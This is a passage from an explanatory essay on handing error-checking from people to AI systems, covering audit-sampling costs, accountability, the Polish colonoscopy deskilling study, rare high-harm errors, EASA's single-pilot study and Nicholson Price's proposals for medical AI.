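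A person can do this by auditing a random 2% of the documents that the machine passes. At $5 each, this costs $10,000 a year. The company produces about 1,920 documents a week, so the auditor reads about 38 of them. With the fault present, about eight of those contain the error, and she finds five or six if her catch rate is 70%. Without the fault, she would find an error only about once every 25 weeks, so two in one week should alarm her. If the fault is present, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least two in the first week. By the end of that week, the fault has affected about 385 documents and done $385,000 of damage.

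| | Expected cost, 2% chance of fault | Expected cost, 5% chance of fault | Cost in a year with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $800,000 | $801,000 | $816,000 |
| Machine without audit | $560,000 | $1,160,000 | $20,160,000 |
| Machine with audit | $178,000 | $189,000 | $555,000 |

The figures for people assume they catch 70% of faulty documents and raise the alarm on the first day. With the audit, the machine is cheaper than people even in the bad year, so the company no longer needs to know whether the chance is 2% or 5%.

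The audit works less well against small faults. If an auditor reads a share *a* of the documents and catches a share *d* of the errors in them, then on average

1/(*ad*)

bad documents go out before she catches the first, however common the fault is. Here that is about 71. A fault in one document in five produces 71 bad documents in less than two days, but a fault in one document in 500 takes more than four months. When the auditor finally catches one, she may also take it for an ordinary miss.

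An auditor is no help if she has the same fault as the machine she is checking, just as the three people at Citibank all held the same false belief about their payment software. She should therefore work from the original sources rather than machine-generated descriptions of them.

### Conditions for handing over the check

The company should first measure the machine's performance on its own documents. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It failed there because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings.

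Suppliers often publish too little for a buyer to tell whether this might happen. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, cites a study of the 903 AI devices that the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator, had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter with results by age.

A moderately sized local test can be enough. If the machine catches 85 of 100 known errors, its true catch rate is probably between 77% and 91%, which is enough to distinguish it from people who caught 70. Planting errors takes less work than collecting natural ones. If 1% of documents contain an error, someone would have to find every error in about 10,000 documents to collect 100.

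The test should also include errors that the AI writer actually made, because the checker must not be prone to the same errors. A checker might catch every error that people planted and still miss the kinds it would make itself. An exact check against an outside record, such as a database of court opinions, avoids much of this problem. The company should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the writing model or the checking model.

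The harm must also be reversible. An audit can stop a fault after a week, but it cannot take back the first 385 documents. The company can refund customers for wrong invoices, but some patients may already have taken a wrong drug dose. A delay can make some actions reversible. For example, a bank that holds a payment for a day can still cancel it during that time. If the harm is severe and no delay is possible, the company should keep a person on the check or use a hard stop.

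Sampling has to continue for as long as the machine does the checking, because its performance can change even if the software does not. Price gives the example of software that hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predictions became much worse in 2020, when the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. Regular sampling is also the last stage of Utah's plan for prescription renewals.

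Finally, the company has to name who is responsible for failures. That person or department needs the authority to switch the machine off and the money to compensate people it harms. Otherwise an auditor who finds a fault in the first week may spend the next three months looking for someone who can act on it.

### Who answers when nobody looked

A person's signature may provide accountability only in name. A reviewer who has 20 seconds for each document is an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish, cited by Naito, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the responsibility for an automated system without having real control over it. This weakens some people's objection that removing the person leaves nobody to blame because a machine cannot be accountable.

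A *Lancet* article, *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that current health care rules obscure the role of institutions. Holding the organisation responsible for errors would correct this and give it a reason to pay for audits, which an individual doctor cannot arrange.

This reply is convincing only if the organisation cannot pass the blame to someone else. If the supplier disclaims liability for all errors in its contract and the hospital says it relied on a certified product, an injured patient may be worse off than if a doctor had signed. European organisations must also still comply with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

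### Lost skill and the colonoscopy study

People who stop checking may lose the ability to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known medical evidence. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the roughly three months after it.

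Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The study does not prove that the software caused the decline. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male, though the decline remained after adjustment for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the result.

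The decline may be partly due to a heavier workload. Counting examinations with AI, the study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second. It is also unclear how much the decline mattered to patients, because the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods.

Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. The doctors may still have known how to find adenomas but looked less carefully because they had got used to the software's help. Practice would help with lost skill but might do less to correct that habit. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* is more optimistic. It describes the result of a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal.

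Even if the software did cause the decline, that loss has to be weighed against the software's benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If doctors gain 8.1 points with the software and lose 6 without it, patients benefit overall as long as the software is used in more than 43% of examinations. But if the 8.1 points are a gain over doctors whose unaided detection had already fallen by 6 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points, and the software has to be used in more than 74% of examinations.

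A hospital that always uses the software would therefore do better on either assumption, until the software fails and the hospital has to depend on doctors who have become worse at working without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that institutions require regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot.

The audit in the illustrative case provides a little of this practice. If $5 pays for six minutes of work, auditing 2,000 documents takes 200 hours a year, which would keep one or two people in practice but not a whole department. A company that wants to be able to return to human checking should include the cost of further practice in the cost of using the machine.

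### Rare errors that do most of the harm

A machine with a high average catch rate can still miss the most harmful errors. Suppose ten of the company's 1,000 errors do $50,000 of harm each and the other 990 do $500 each. The average is still about $1,000. If the machine misses all ten of the serious errors and 140 of the others, its catch rate is still 85%, but the errors it misses do $570,000 of harm instead of $150,000. People who catch 70% of both kinds miss errors that do about $299,000 of harm.

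The machine still costs less in total, at $580,000 against about $799,000. But the saving comes entirely from cheaper checking, and the people harmed by the errors are worse off. Random audits will not reveal this soon, because a 2% sample would include one of the ten serious errors only about once every five years.

The company could have people check unusual documents. If it can identify 2,000 documents that contain all ten serious errors, checking them by hand costs $10,000 and prevents about $350,000 of harm. It should choose them by features known in advance, such as a very large sum or a patient with a rare disease, rather than by the machine's confidence. Nobody can list every kind of unusual case, though, so some serious errors will remain among the documents that only the machine checks.

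### More items and more missed errors

Cheap checking can also lead a company to produce more. In the illustrative case, the machine misses half as many errors as people do. If the company doubles its output to 200,000 documents, the machine misses 300 errors, as many as people missed before. At three times the original output, it misses 450.

Naito cites evidence that AI raises output where anyone may submit work. In a study of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, authors who adopted language models produced 23.7% to 89.3% more, depending on their field and background. With those increases, the share of papers with an undetected error would have to fall by 19% to 47% to keep the number of such papers constant.

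The comparison should also include the value of the additional work. But in a patent office or a court, applicants gain from submitting more while the public bears much of the harm.

Those institutions could cap the amount of work they admit, as Naito proposes. In his simulation, a cap delayed the point at which reviewers run out of time by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. He assumed the input ranges instead of measuring them. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect on the workload wore off within about six years.

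### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would remove the second pilot's check for up to two and a half hours at a time. Pilots may already rest in their seats, but for no more than 45 minutes. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether the proposal could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

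*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the error only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten et al. think an aircraft system could take over some predictable cross-checks, but they found nothing that could replace a colleague for all tasks and decisions.

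A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill. In an older simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation, and judged the available sensors less accurate than a co-pilot. If the second pilot is asleep, they are not immediately useful after waking, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In the experiment on fatigue, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls.

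Some results were more favourable. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been flying alone while the other rested. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, which made the test easier.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the proposal was dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the planned systems, so they could not judge how well those would work. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and doubts that the new risks could ever be managed well enough. It may be right, though its members also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

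Replacing this check is hard to justify because a missed error could kill hundreds of people and the existing human check works fairly well. The savings are also uncertain, because Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

EASA now plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology in two-pilot flights and to consider smaller crews only if the technology proves useful there. Testing a device with two pilots is a safe way to find out whether it catches errors, but it will not show how a tired pilot would manage alone with the device, because the second pilot will still be there to help.

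### Medicine where no specialist is available

In an interview with Michigan Law, Price points out that AI could bring care to people who cannot see a specialist, but not if a specialist has to approve every result. If a clinic needs an eye doctor to check the results of its eye-screening program, it could have asked that doctor to examine the patients instead.

He also thinks many available clinicians make poor checkers because they lack time and training. In the short term, he wants hospitals to give them a clear and limited role. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying it, and a hospital should tell doctors which it expects.

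According to The Regulatory Review, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to eventually evaluate AI systems as independent tools, with minimal clinician oversight during the tests. Experts would check random samples after a product reaches the market. This proposal goes further than the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The human check in Price's comparison may not be available. For a clinic with no specialist, the alternative to the program may be an untrained person's guess or a journey that many patients will never make. A program that misses 15% of cases could do much good there, though it would be a poor substitute for a specialist who misses 5%.

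Price himself identified a difficulty with his proposal in *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*. Developers tend to train medical AI at leading hospitals, whose patients differ from those at clinics with few resources. The developer's test results are therefore least likely to apply in the clinics that most need AI to work alone, and these clinics are also the least able to run their own tests. In more recent work, Price describes current monitoring of medical AI as deeply inadequate, so someone would have to build and pay for the spot-checks before clinics could rely on them.

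Both EASA and Price want evidence of the machine's performance before a person's role is reduced, but EASA compares the machine with the second pilot airlines already have, while Price compares it with having no specialist, as in some clinics. The same eye-screening program could therefore be acceptable in a remote clinic and unacceptable in a city hospital with three eye doctors. A regulator that accepts the lack of a specialist as a reason to use the program should also ask whether the hospital could hire one, because otherwise a hospital could dismiss its eye doctors and then cite their absence to justify the program.
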